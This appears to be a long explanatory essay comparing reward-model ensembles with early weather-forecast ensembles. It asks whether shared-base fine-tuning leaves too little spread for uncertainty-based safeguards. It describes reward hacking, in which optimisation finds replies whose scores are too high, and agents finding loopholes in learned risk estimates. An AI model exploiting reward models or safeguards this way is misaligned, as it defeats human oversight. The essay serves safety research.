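# Do ensembles of fine-tuned language models understate their uncertainty, as early weather ensembles did?

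## Ensembles, spread and pessimistic safeguards

An ensemble is a set of models or forecasts, called members, that all estimate the same quantity. People commonly use the disagreement between members, called the spread, to measure how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose five reward models, which are trained to score another model's output, give a reply scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. The average is 2.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. A system that withholds replies only when its reward models disagree would send this one. If careful human judges would have scored the reply −1.0 on the same scale, the average is off by 3.1, about twenty times the spread, and the error can't be detected from the five scores alone.

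*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of such a case, in which every reward model in the ensemble rated a long-winded assistant reply positively even though it did not respond to the user. Whether the ensemble's spread could have revealed the error depends a good deal on how its members were produced.

### From one base model to five members

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. It can change all of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the base weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a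 LoRA adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

To make a reward model, developers take a base model, replace the final layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tune it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better reply in each pair. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

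P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Because only the difference matters, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. Two members might therefore rank every reply identically and still have a large spread in their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues remove this spurious disagreement by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

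Pretraining takes much more compute than fine-tuning, so the obvious way to get five reward models is to fine-tune the same base model five times, which produces a shared-base ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built one whose members have identical data and settings and differ only in random seed, which fixes the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built another and also drew a different random half of the comparisons for each member. An independent-seed ensemble takes more compute because it repeats the pretraining for every member, with a different random initialisation and data order. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes to compare the two designs.

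### Noise and ignorance

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). People often disagree about which of two replies is better, and Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. If two thirds of people prefer reply A, the best possible prediction is 67%, and more data will not improve it. Epistemic uncertainty can arise where the training data contain few prompts of a certain kind. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that high epistemic uncertainty on a kind of prompt is a sign that collecting more data of that kind would probably improve the model.

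An ensemble offers a way to tell noise from ignorance. The variance of its pooled prediction is the sum of two parts. Practitioners read the average of the members' own variances as aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and the variance between the members' predictions as epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. For example, if the pooled prediction for a pair of replies is 50%, the total variance is 0.25. If all five members predict 50%, the whole 0.25 counts as noise. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, 0.17 counts as noise and 0.08 as ignorance, which, unlike noise, is a reason to gather more information.

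This reading can fail because all five members may share the same error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, define epistemic uncertainty as the expected deviation from the true process that generates the data. That includes any systematic deviation that remains after averaging over all the models that training might have produced. Disagreement between members cannot reveal this shared error, and the split just described can even count it as noise. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of linear models fitted to a strongly non-linear problem, where each model misses the curve and treats its misses as randomness in the data. *JUCAL* holds that the problem disappears once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues disagree, because finite data and the regularisation that training needs (the devices that keep a model from fitting its data too closely) can bias even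 a very flexible model. Their objection carries more weight for a large language model, because the network is clearly flexible but training may still have biased it.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

People who call an ensemble's uncertainty "good" may mean any of three things.

- **Calibrated averages.** Among all the cases where the pooled prediction is 70%, the event happens 70% of the time.
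- **Spread that matches error on average.** Over many cases, the typical disagreement between members is as large as the typical distance between their mean and the truth.
- **Spread that follows error from case to case.** Members disagree more on the cases where their mean is further off.

An ensemble's average predictions can be calibrated even when they are uninformative and its members never disagree. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes a predictor that ignores the preceding text and always gives each word its overall frequency in the language. It is perfectly calibrated, since a word to which it assigns 5% turns up 5% of the time, but it is nearly useless. Five copies of it would make a perfectly calibrated ensemble with no spread on either easy or hard passages.

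A spread of the right average size can also be uninformative. For example, if the error is 0.2 on half of all replies and 1.4 on the other half, the root-mean-square error is 1.0. An ensemble whose spread is 1.0 on every reply matches that error on average but doesn't help decide which replies to check. An ensemble whose spread is 0.02 on the first half and 0.14 on the second correctly identifies the worse half but understates the error tenfold on every reply.

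The difference matters for safeguards. A team that sends the most disputed 5% of replies to a human needs only the ranking of replies by spread to be right. A rule that subtracts a penalty from a score also depends on the size of the spread, which must be right or at least wrong by a known factor. Good calibration does not show that the spread is accurate, so Gleave and Irving tested the two separately. They compared pooled probabilities with human choices to test calibration, then used a synthetic data set with known true probabilities to test whether members varied more where the error was larger.

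### What pessimistic safeguards do with disagreement

Reward models are also used to select replies and to train language models. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n replies and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training shifts the language model itself towards output that scores well. Both procedures find good replies, but they also find replies whose scores are too high, and this becomes more likely the harder the system searches. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. It is the main reason to distrust a high score when ensemble members disagree about it.

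A pessimistic safeguard turns that suspicion into a rule. The simplest version uses the lowest score any member gives, which lowers 2.1 to 1.9 on the five scores above. Coste and colleagues say this prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

Another version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, or of the variance, from the mean. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.94. Bringing the score down to the true −1.0 would take a multiple of nearly twenty, which would also give low scores to many good replies on which members differ by an ordinary amount. Choosing the multiple is already difficult, and it is harder when the spread is too small.

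Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules belong to one family. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lower scores in the ensemble but is penalised for departing from the original weights. A very large penalty gives the plain mean, and no penalty gives the lowest score. Between these extremes, if the scores follow a bell curve, the result is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The adversary can only reweight scores that members have given, so the result can never fall below the lowest one. Hahami and colleagues therefore consider a variance-penalised score below that floor too pessimistic. That judgement is sound if the members cover the real possibilities, but someone who suspects that they share a large error has good reason to go lower. The paper also says that the usefulness of the variance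 penalty depends on whether the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

The remaining option is to leave the score unchanged and pass the decision to an expert. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), a method for training a controller by imitation, includes a "doubt rule" that lets the learner act only if its ensemble's variance is below a threshold. Otherwise the expert acts. The expert can also be another model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send the pairs on which a reward model is uncertain to a stronger and more expensive language model.

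Deferral works best when the system can tell its own ignorance from noise. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) compares three options. Let I be the loss that even the expert would suffer on a question, and R the additional loss from using the cheap model. Acting on the cheap model's answer gives a loss of I + R, asking the expert gives I plus a fee, and declining to answer gives a fixed penalty. Asking is better than acting exactly when R exceeds the fee, whatever the value of I. So the fact that a question is hard for everyone is a bad reason to ask the expert, and declining may be better.

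Ordinary calibration does not measure R. If a model predicts 50% on each of a hundred yes-or-no questions, they may all be coin tosses, or half may have a certain yes and half a certain no. The model is calibrated either way, but an expert helps only in the second case. Peale and colleagues therefore require what they call higher-order calibration, which means that among inputs that receive the same prediction, the predicted mixture of true probabilities has to match the actual mixture. Checking this takes several independent labels for each input. When ensemble members share an error, R is large but their disagreement puts it near zero, so a deferral rule does not send the case to the expert.

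### The truth has to be among the hypotheses

The mathematical case for acting on the worst plausible prediction rests on idealised agents. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that holds a large set of possible models of how its environment responds to actions and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 0.95. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those models. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor acts instead.

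Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this sort will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers cannot describe the event. The proof uses an altered model of the environment, identical to the true one except that reward is zero for ever once the event occurs. Until then the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour the true one over the altered one. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore avoids the action or calls the mentor. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the altered model's prior probability. For w = 0.01 and β = 0.9999, that is 1%. For a fixed β, the bound becomes useless as w approaches zero.

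The theorem thus requires the true environment to be in the set, and it also requires a model that can detect the event. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption because their set may include essentially every computable world-model, but as a result nobody can run their agent in full.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the same idea with a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The others could outvote that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct one. Since real theories differ in plausibility, Bengio and colleagues weight the probability of harm under each theory by the theory's own probability given the data, and look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. Given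 enough independent data from an unchanging source, the probability of harm under this theory is an upper bound on the true one. When the data are not independent or their source changes, they prove a bound that holds with a stated probability, using the highest probability of harm predicted by any of a small set of credible theories.

Both bounds require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is excluded, belief will settle on the theories whose overall predictions are closest to its own. Such a theory can still be wrong about the rare harmful cases that a safeguard exists to catch. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open problem how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk, which is a form of reward hacking.

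A reward-model ensemble has very few members, and the lowest-score rule works only if at least one of them scores the bad reply low enough, though that member need not be right about everything. Adding members helps only if the way of producing them could yield such a member. Gleave and Irving conjectured that fine-tuning makes this harder, because a model has to stay near its base to benefit from pretraining, and members that all stay near one base will resemble each other. Weather forecasters had a similar worry about ensembles run from a single forecast model, and the spread of their early ensembles did prove too narrow. For language models, the question is whether members fine-tuned from one base differ in the errors that matter or inherit those errors from the base.

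## How early weather ensembles were found to be too narrow

A numerical weather forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, which a computer model then steps forward in time. Experiments in the 1960s suggested that small errors in the analysis would spoil the forecast after about two weeks. European governments set up the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in the 1970s to forecast the weather within that limit, and at first it relied on one best-guess forecast at a time. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, Palmer (2018) recalls that when some of its scientists proposed running many forecasts together, others argued that the computer time should go into the single forecast, because a good enough model would eventually eliminate the occasional bad failure. Palmer helped to build the first ensembles at both the UK Met Office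 and the ECMWF, so he is describing a debate in which he took a side.

### Why one forecast was not enough

The two-week limit is an average. How fast an error grows on a particular day depends on the weather that day. Suppose the state of the atmosphere were a single number x that changes at the rate F(x). A small error δ in x then changes at the rate

dδ/dt = F′(x) · δ

where F′ is the slope of F. If F is a straight line, its slope is the same everywhere and errors always grow at the same pace. The equations of the atmosphere are not linear, so the pace varies with the state. With F(x) = x², for example, the slope is 2x, and an error grows three times as fast at x = 3 as at x = 1 and shrinks wherever x is negative. Forecasters can therefore do well in most weeks and still be badly wrong about tomorrow.

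In October 1987, British forecasters failed to predict a storm that brought hurricane-force gusts to southern England. Palmer argues that a more detailed model does not prevent such failures and may make them worse, because it also reproduces more of the instability that amplifies errors.

Some researchers hoped instead to predict how good each single forecast would be. Palmer also worked on this and found a large-scale pressure pattern that was a good guide to forecast errors over the Pacific and North America. But people who knew in 1987 that a forecast of a fairly calm day might be wrong would still not have known to prepare for a storm. An ensemble with enough spread could have included some members in which the storm occurred.

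By then the Met Office already had an ensemble for forecasts a month ahead. From November 1985 it ran a global model seven times for each forecast, starting from analyses 12 hours apart, and turned the resulting weather patterns into probabilities. Palmer believes this was the first real-time system of its kind. The ensemble fitted in easily because the Met Office's statistical methods for monthly forecasts already produced probabilities, whereas forecasts for the coming week had no tradition of using them.

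### Random noise that died away

An ensemble for the coming week needs starting states that differ by about the likely error in the analysis. Palmer wanted at least thirty members to estimate the probability of extreme events. The Met Office's method, which used analyses taken 12 hours apart, could not supply that many suitable starting states. Seven analyses reach back three days, but thirty would reach back two weeks.

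The obvious alternative was to add random noise to the latest analysis. Tony Hollingsworth, the ECMWF's head of research, had tried this with pairs of forecasts, using noise that was independent from place to place. The model damped the noise exponentially, so the two forecasts did not drift apart, even though small errors in the atmosphere tend to grow.

The damping came from the model's diffusion, which smooths out differences between neighbouring points. For example, if each point keeps half its value at every step and adds a quarter of each neighbour's value, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 from point to point disappears in one step, while a wave 20 points long loses only about 2% of its height. Independent noise consists largely of patterns like the first. The errors in an analysis are also largest at small scales, because observations are too far apart to determine the details.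 Small-scale noise therefore represented forecasters' uncertainty reasonably well, but the model removed it before it could affect the forecast. Adding more noise would have been a poor remedy, because exponential damping removes the same fraction of a perturbation whatever its size.

Palmer writes that the problem of too little spread "has dogged ensemble forecasting ever since". Meteorologists call an ensemble underdispersed when its spread is smaller than its error, so that the truth falls outside the range of its members too often. Language models fine-tuned with different random seeds could similarly disagree too little if fine-tuning leads them all to nearly the same function.

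Forecasters solved this first problem by choosing perturbations that the model would amplify. The ECMWF calculated singular vectors, the patterns that would grow fastest over the first two days. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) "bred" growing patterns by repeatedly running a forecast from a perturbed state and scaling its difference from the unperturbed forecast back down. Both centres began running ensembles operationally in December 1992. The ECMWF's first version had 33 members, one from the unperturbed analysis and 32 from perturbed ones.

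### The error that all members had in common

The new perturbations grew, but the ensembles were still too narrow. According to Palmer, the ECMWF's ensembles had somewhat too little spread by day 7 outside the tropics and far too little by day 3 in the tropics.

All the members ran the same model. A weather model has to approximate processes that are too small for its grid, such as the rising air in a thundercloud, and these approximations are partly wrong. These shared errors can push every member's forecast away from the truth in the same direction. The members still disagree because they start from different states, but their spread doesn't reflect uncertainty about the model.

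Suppose that by day 7 the errors in the starting state have grown to a typical size of 3 degrees, and the model's own faults add an independent error of 4 degrees. The total error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 degrees. An ensemble that represents the starting errors perfectly but ignores the model's faults will have a spread of 3 degrees. Its spread-error ratio, the spread divided by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean, is then 0.6 instead of 1. (For a small ensemble, the spread first needs a correction for the number of members.) Adding members won't fix this, because a thousand runs would only estimate the same 3-degree spread more precisely.

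Forecasters could get the right spread on day 7 by making the starting perturbations two thirds larger, but the ensemble would then have about two thirds too much spread on day 1, when the model's faults have had little effect yet. Palmer rejected this remedy at the ECMWF for that reason, but other centres accepted the compromise. *A Comparison of the ECMWF, MSC, and NCEP Global Ensemble Prediction Systems* (Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Meteorological Service of Canada multiplied its perturbations to the observations by 1.8 to make up for model error that its ensemble did not represent well enough. NCEP also started with more spread than its estimate of the analysis error justified, which made the first days of the forecast slightly worse and the later ones better.

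Similarly, if reward models inherit an error from a shared base model, their spread would not reflect it. The weather case shows that such an error can matter even when members visibly disagree and their disagreement reflects a real source of uncertainty.

Meteorologists were less sure how much of the total error came from the model. *Ensemble Forecasting* (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2007) describes Edward Lorenz's method of comparing two forecasts for the same moment that started at different times, in this case 12 hours apart. Both forecasts use the same model, so the rate at which they diverge gives an estimate of how starting errors grow, and any forecast error beyond that growth suggests a problem with the model. The differences initially doubled in about two days, and by this method a large part of the forecast error came from the starting state. Leutbecher and Palmer caution that the difference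 between two forecasts may not resemble the unknown error in a real estimate of the starting state.

Even when the model contributes only a small share of the forecast error, leaving that share out can make an ensemble noticeably too narrow. If errors in the starting state account for 80% of the squared error and model errors for 20%, an ensemble that represents only the first has a spread-to-error ratio of √0.8, or about 0.89. The two sources are also hard to separate, because forecasters estimate each new starting state by combining observations with a recent forecast, so a faulty model affects the starting state too. Leutbecher and Palmer therefore offer inadequate representation of model error only as a possible explanation for the missing spread.

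### Measurements from the 1990s

Hamill and Colucci (1997), in *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts*, tested a 15-member ensemble on 15 days between September 1995 and January 1996. The ensemble already had some variety in its models, with ten members from one regional model and five from another. If the truth behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to take any of the 16 places when all the values are sorted, so it should fall outside the members' range in 2 of 16 cases, or 12.5%. Hamill and Colucci found that the 16 places were not equally common. They attributed this mostly to faults in the models and starting states, after considering whether errors in the data used as truth might be responsible.

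Observations can also fall unequally among the ranked members because of a bias, for example when all members are too cold, so the finding alone does not show that the ensemble had too little spread. Ideally, all members would be equally accurate, but Hamill and Colucci found that some members of their ensemble were more accurate than others, mainly because their starting states came from different methods. By 1997, however, narrowness was a familiar complaint. Sivillo (1997) cited several groups, including Hamill and Colucci, for the claim that ensembles often underestimate the range of possibilities and that their probabilities need correction.

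An experiment in May 1998 gave more direct evidence about the role of the model. *Objective Verification of the SAMEX '98 Ensemble Forecasts* (Hou, Kalnay and Drogemeier, 1999) analysed 36-hour forecasts for the central and eastern United States from four regional models. Three models supplied five members each and the fourth supplied ten. The combined 25-member ensemble had much more spread than any of the single-model ensembles.

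Larger ensembles miss the truth less often simply because they have more members, so Hou and colleagues compared each ensemble's miss rate with the ideal rate for its size. In a reliable ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member, so it should fall outside the range of the n members in a fraction 2/(n + 1) of cases. That is 33% for five members but only 7.7% for 25. The combined ensemble exceeded its ideal rate by less than 10 percentage points in most comparisons, and did better than every single-model ensemble for every variable and forecast time.

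Hou and colleagues also formed a four-member ensemble from the one unperturbed forecast of each model. It came even closer to its ideal rate of 40% than the full 25-member ensemble came to its own, and for air pressure at sea level it had slightly too much spread. These four unperturbed forecasts came closer to the right range than five or ten perturbed runs of one model.

The experiment could not show that the models alone were responsible, because some of the four also started from different analyses. It had complete results for only eight days. Combining different models also did not remove the errors they shared. The combined ensemble was too cold about 1.5 kilometres above the ground, and this error grew as the forecast went on.

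### Three global systems in 2002

By 2002 the ECMWF, Canada and the United States were all running global ensembles, each with a different design. Buizza and colleagues compared them over May, June and July of that year.

| | ECMWF | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation since | December 1992 | February 1998 | December 1992 |
| Perturbed members per run | 50 | 16 | 10 |
| Forecast model | One, with random changes to its physics | Two, with several versions of the physics | One, unchanged |
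| Spread at the start | Close to the estimated analysis error | About twice the ECMWF's | About twice the ECMWF's |
| Growth of spread after day 1 | Fastest | Intermediate | Slowest |

Buizza and colleagues used ten perturbed members from each system to make the comparison fair. They compared only the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (roughly 5.5 kilometres), over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. They concluded that none of the three systems had enough spread to capture reality systematically, and that none represented every source of forecast error. According to Leutbecher and Palmer, the spread in the three major systems became too small at about day 5.

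The Canadian and US ensembles had too much spread early in the forecast and too little later on. In *Assessment of the status of global ensemble prediction*, a 2003 version of the study, Buizza and colleagues describe both ensembles' spread as adequate around days 2 and 3, when it went from too large to too small. Testing either ensemble only at that point would have revealed no problem.

The ECMWF's ensemble had a different fault, which was hidden by averaging. On day 1 its average spread was about right, but the truth fell outside the range of its members too often. Buizza and colleagues explain that too little spread in some regions can cancel too much in others when spread is averaged over the whole area. Counting how often the truth falls outside the range avoids this problem, because extra spread in one place doesn't undo a miss in another.

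The three systems give mixed evidence on whether an ensemble needs several models. Canada's was the only one with two, and it had the fewest excess misses, perhaps because its members had different biases. But its spread grew more slowly than that of the ECMWF ensemble, which used a single model with random changes to its physics. The ECMWF introduced these changes ("stochastic physics") in October 1998, and in an earlier version of the system they had added only about 6% to the spread on day 7. Buizza and colleagues thought that random changes might widen an ensemble at least as effectively as a second model, but noted that some models produce more active weather than others, which could also explain the difference in growth. The US ensemble used one model without random changes, and its spread grew most slowly after the first day, as one would expect if ensembles were too narrow because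 they left out model uncertainty.

It is less certain how far the ECMWF system fell short. The 2003 version states that error grew faster than spread in that system too, and that no existing way of representing model error was satisfactory. In the published paper, the specific statement that spread grew too slowly covers only the Canadian and US systems, although the overall conclusion covers all three.

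Buizza and colleagues checked each ensemble against its own centre's analysis, an estimate of the true weather that the centre had produced with the help of its own forecast model. Where observations are sparse, the forecast and the analysis can therefore contain the same mistake. The measured error is then too small, and the ensemble looks more reliable than it is, especially in the first days. Because this kind of test tends to hide a shortage of spread, the shortage they found at longer range is harder to dismiss.

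### How long the repair took

Palmer compared ensemble spread with forecast error for the whole of 2016, again using the 500-hectopascal height in the northern hemisphere. The two matched closely in the ECMWF ensemble, but the Met Office and NCEP ensembles were still clearly too narrow. ECMWF had needed up to 24 years from the first operational forecasts to achieve this match, which still depended on singular vectors. Without them, its ensemble would have been far too narrow.

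The match did not extend to every kind of forecast. In a 2016 experiment with detailed short-range models over the United States, the ensembles were much too narrow for radar reflectivity, which indicates heavy rain. Palmer also describes many seasonal rainfall forecasts as far from reliable, and blames model errors. A centre could therefore have the right spread for large-scale pressure patterns next week but the wrong spread for rain tomorrow or next season.

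In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) use the ECMWF's operational ensemble as a reference and check it against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Averaged over six weather variables, the ensemble's spread-error ratio is 1.24 on day 1 and then settles just above 1. On average across these variables, the ensemble is no longer too narrow, and on day 1 it is somewhat too wide.

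Almeida and colleagues mainly study an ensemble they built from Aardvark Weather, a neural network that turns raw observations into a single forecast. They added randomness in two places. Learned noise varies the network's estimate of the starting state, and dropout, which switches off a random 5% of units, varies the part that steps the forecast forward. Combining seven versions of each gives 49 members. They then fine-tuned the network with a score that depends on both the members' accuracy and their spread.

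At the starting time, when only the learned noise contributes, the ratio averages 0.60, ranging from 0.43 for the 500-hectopascal height to 0.68 for the north–south wind. Once the forecast begins and dropout contributes, the average rises to 1.03 on day 1, then falls to 0.95 on day 5 and 0.93 on day 10. Averaged over days 1 to 10, the ratio for individual variables ranges from 0.92, for temperature near the ground, to 0.97. Almeida and colleagues did not widen the spread afterwards to get these figures.

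Despite its ratio close to 1, this forecast is 71% worse than the ECMWF's ensemble on day 1, and still 9–17% worse by day 10, on a score that combines accuracy and spread. The ratio is close to 1 because the spread is about as large as the errors, which are rather larger than the ECMWF's. A separately fine-tuned version predicts temperature and wind at individual weather stations. Its spread is slightly too narrow throughout, with ratios between 0.80 and 0.97.

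An ensemble can also have the right total spread when too much of it comes from the wrong source. On day 1, dropout supplies 87% of the variance between members, although forecasters usually expect the starting state to dominate this early. Almeida and colleagues retrained the forecasting part of the network on starting states without added noise, so that training could not make dropout compensate for errors in them. The share of variance from the starting state rose from 14% to 25%. Some of the dropout spread in the original ensemble therefore compensated for uncertainty about the starting state, much as Canada's enlarged perturbations had compensated for errors in its models.

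## Testing whether an ensemble's spread matches its error

Judging whether an ensemble has too little spread requires a standard for how much it should have. Meteorologists get one by treating the truth as an extra member. In *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, Bröcker and Kantz (2011) call an ensemble reliable if its members and the truth are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same however one reorders them. If someone shuffled the truth in with the forecasts of a reliable five-member ensemble and removed the labels, nobody could pick out the truth more than one time in six.

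Exchangeable quantities don't have to be independent. On a hot day, the members' forecasts and the true temperature are all high, so over a whole summer they are strongly correlated. Bröcker and Kantz point out that members drawn independently for each forecast are no longer independent once different forecasts are pooled, but they remain exchangeable. This matters because each case has only one truth, so any real test has to pool many cases.

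### The spread-error rule

Suppose that in one case the n members and the truth all scatter independently around the same centre, with variance s². The ensemble mean misses the centre by a random amount with variance s²/n, and the truth misses it by a random amount with variance s². The two amounts are independent, so their variances add up:

expected squared error of the ensemble mean = s² + s²/n = (n + 1)/n × s²

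The unbiased variance of the members, which is the sum of their squared deviations from the ensemble mean divided by n − 1, estimates s². The true s² can change from case to case, but the equation holds each time, so it also holds on average:

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (n + 1)/n × average unbiased variance

Exchangeability alone is enough for this result. Let σ² be the variance of each member and of the truth over all cases, and let c be the covariance of any two of them. The expected unbiased variance is then σ² − c, because the part that the members have in common cancels out when one subtracts their mean. The expected squared error is

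σ²/n + (n − 1)c/n + σ² − 2c = (n + 1)/n × (σ² − c)

The first two terms together are the variance of the ensemble mean, the third is the variance of the truth, and the last subtracts twice the covariance between the ensemble mean and the truth.

The spread-error ratio is the square root of the ratio of the rule's right-hand side to its left. For example, the five reward scores 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 have an unbiased variance of 0.025. Suppose a five-member ensemble has this variance on average over many replies, and its mean has an average squared error of 0.12. The corrected variance is 6/5 × 0.025 = 0.03, and the spread-error ratio is √(0.03/0.12) = 0.5. The ensemble has half the spread of a reliable ensemble with the same error.

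The correction for ensemble size matters a good deal when there are only five members. Leutbecher and Palmer divide by n instead of n − 1 when they calculate the variance, as some software does by default, and the correct factor is then (n + 1)/(n − 1). Using that variance without the correction gives a spread-to-error ratio of 0.82 for a perfectly reliable five-member ensemble, which might then seem too narrow. With 50 members, the ratio is 0.98. It is also important to average the variances before taking the square root. If half the cases have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half 0.3, the average standard deviation is 0.20, but the square root of the average variance is 0.22.

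### Sorting cases by spread

A ratio of 1 over all cases doesn't show that members disagree more when their mean is further off. To test this, one can sort the cases by spread, divide them into bins of equal size, and plot the root-mean-square error in each bin against the corrected spread. If spread matches error in every bin, the points lie on the diagonal. If the ensemble is too narrow by a constant factor, error is higher than spread by that factor in every bin. A flat line means that spread gives no information about which cases have larger errors.

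Leutbecher and Palmer did this for 89 forecasts by the ECMWF ensemble from February to April 2006. They compared the forecast 500-hectopascal height with the later analysis at 2,160 points in the northern middle latitudes, and sorted the 192,240 pairs of spread and error into 20 bins. For forecasts five and ten days ahead, the spread in each bin was a fairly accurate guide to the error. For forecasts two days ahead, error rose with spread but not steeply enough, so it was smaller than the spread where the members disagreed most and larger where they disagreed least.

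Some of this success came from geography, since forecasts are always harder in some places than in others. Leutbecher and Palmer therefore divided the data at each point by the average spread there and repeated the comparison. On day 5, this reduced the ratio of the error in the highest bin to the error in the lowest from about 4.5 to about 2.7. The ensemble still identified the less predictable days, but a map of average errors would have shown a good part of the original contrast. A reward-model ensemble could similarly look informative just because its members disagree more about mathematics than about small talk.

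Binning is also harder to interpret for small ensembles, because five members give a very noisy estimate of variance. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every case and the members and the truth follow a bell curve. By chance, the estimated variance averages about 0.26 in the fifth of cases where it is lowest and about 2.1 in the fifth where it is highest. The mean squared error is 1.2 in both groups. This reliable ensemble would appear to have about half the spread it needs in the lowest bin and about one and a half times the spread it needs in the highest.

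Testers can allow for this by working out what a reliable ensemble of the same size would look like. In *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster pick one member at random in each case and treat it as the truth. The other members are then reliable by construction, and testers can plot their spread and error in the same way. With five members, only four remain to calculate the spread, so this comparison is slightly noisier than the real test.

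In a recent weather model, the bins revealed overconfidence that the average ratio did not show. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026), in *Xaurora*, fine-tuned Aurora, a pretrained network that makes a single forecast, with LoRA and some small additions so that it produces ensembles. The members come from one fine-tuned network that receives different random noise for each, so the ensemble is not quite the same as a set of separately fine-tuned models. It was generally too narrow, especially in the first days. Walt and colleagues then stretched the members' deviations from their mean by factors fitted on the previous year's forecasts. This brought the average ratio close to 1 and made the rank histograms, explained below, much flatter. In the binned plot, however, the curve moved towards the diagonal but kept its slope, and the ensemble remained overconfident where its members disagreed least.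 A safeguard that acts only on disagreement would let those cases through.

### Why a good ensemble can have a modest correlation

The correlation between spread and absolute error is a poor substitute for the bins, because it is not close to 1 even for a perfect ensemble. Spread predicts only the typical size of an error. If the spread is 1 and errors follow a bell curve, a tenth of the errors are smaller than 0.13 and another tenth are larger than 1.64.

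The ceiling is easy to derive for a large ensemble. In a case with standard deviation s, the absolute error is s × |z|, where z follows the standard bell curve. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.8. Let g be the square of the average spread divided by the average of the squared spread, so that g is 1 if the spread never changes and falls towards 0 as it varies more. The correlation is then

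√(2/π) × √[(1 − g)/(1 − 2g/π)]

It approaches 0.8 when spread varies enormously between cases and falls to zero when spread is constant. For variance and squared error, the upper limit is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

Real ensembles are well below the limit of 0.8. In *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, Grimit and Mass use a simple simulation to find the highest correlation one should expect. In each of 10,000 cases, they draw a spread from a log-normal distribution, then draw all the members and the truth from the same bell curve with that spread. In real weather ensembles, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. With these values, the formula above gives a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53 for a large and perfectly reliable ensemble.

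A tester should therefore compare the measured correlation with the highest value attainable for the same ensemble. Hopson and colleagues did this for ECMWF rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin, again treating a random member as the truth to estimate the attainable value. Across four lead times, the actual correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41, and the attainable ones between 0.49 and 0.68. The actual correlation was nearly three quarters of the attainable one at three of the lead times and about half at the fourth.

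They also compared the ensemble with a statistical model that took much less computation and based the expected error only on the amount of rain forecast. The statistical model did better on correlation. In a binned comparison, it was slightly better at short range and slightly worse at long range. This comparison is a demanding but fair test for any ensemble. If the length of a reply predicts a reward model's errors as well as the disagreement among five models does, there is little reason to run five models instead of one.

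Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the spread, because dividing every spread by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. It is therefore more useful for judging a human-review rule than for setting a penalty. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue on statistical grounds that spread is most useful when it is much larger or smaller than usual. A review rule that acts on the top 5% of spreads uses the unusually large ones.

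### Counting where the truth falls

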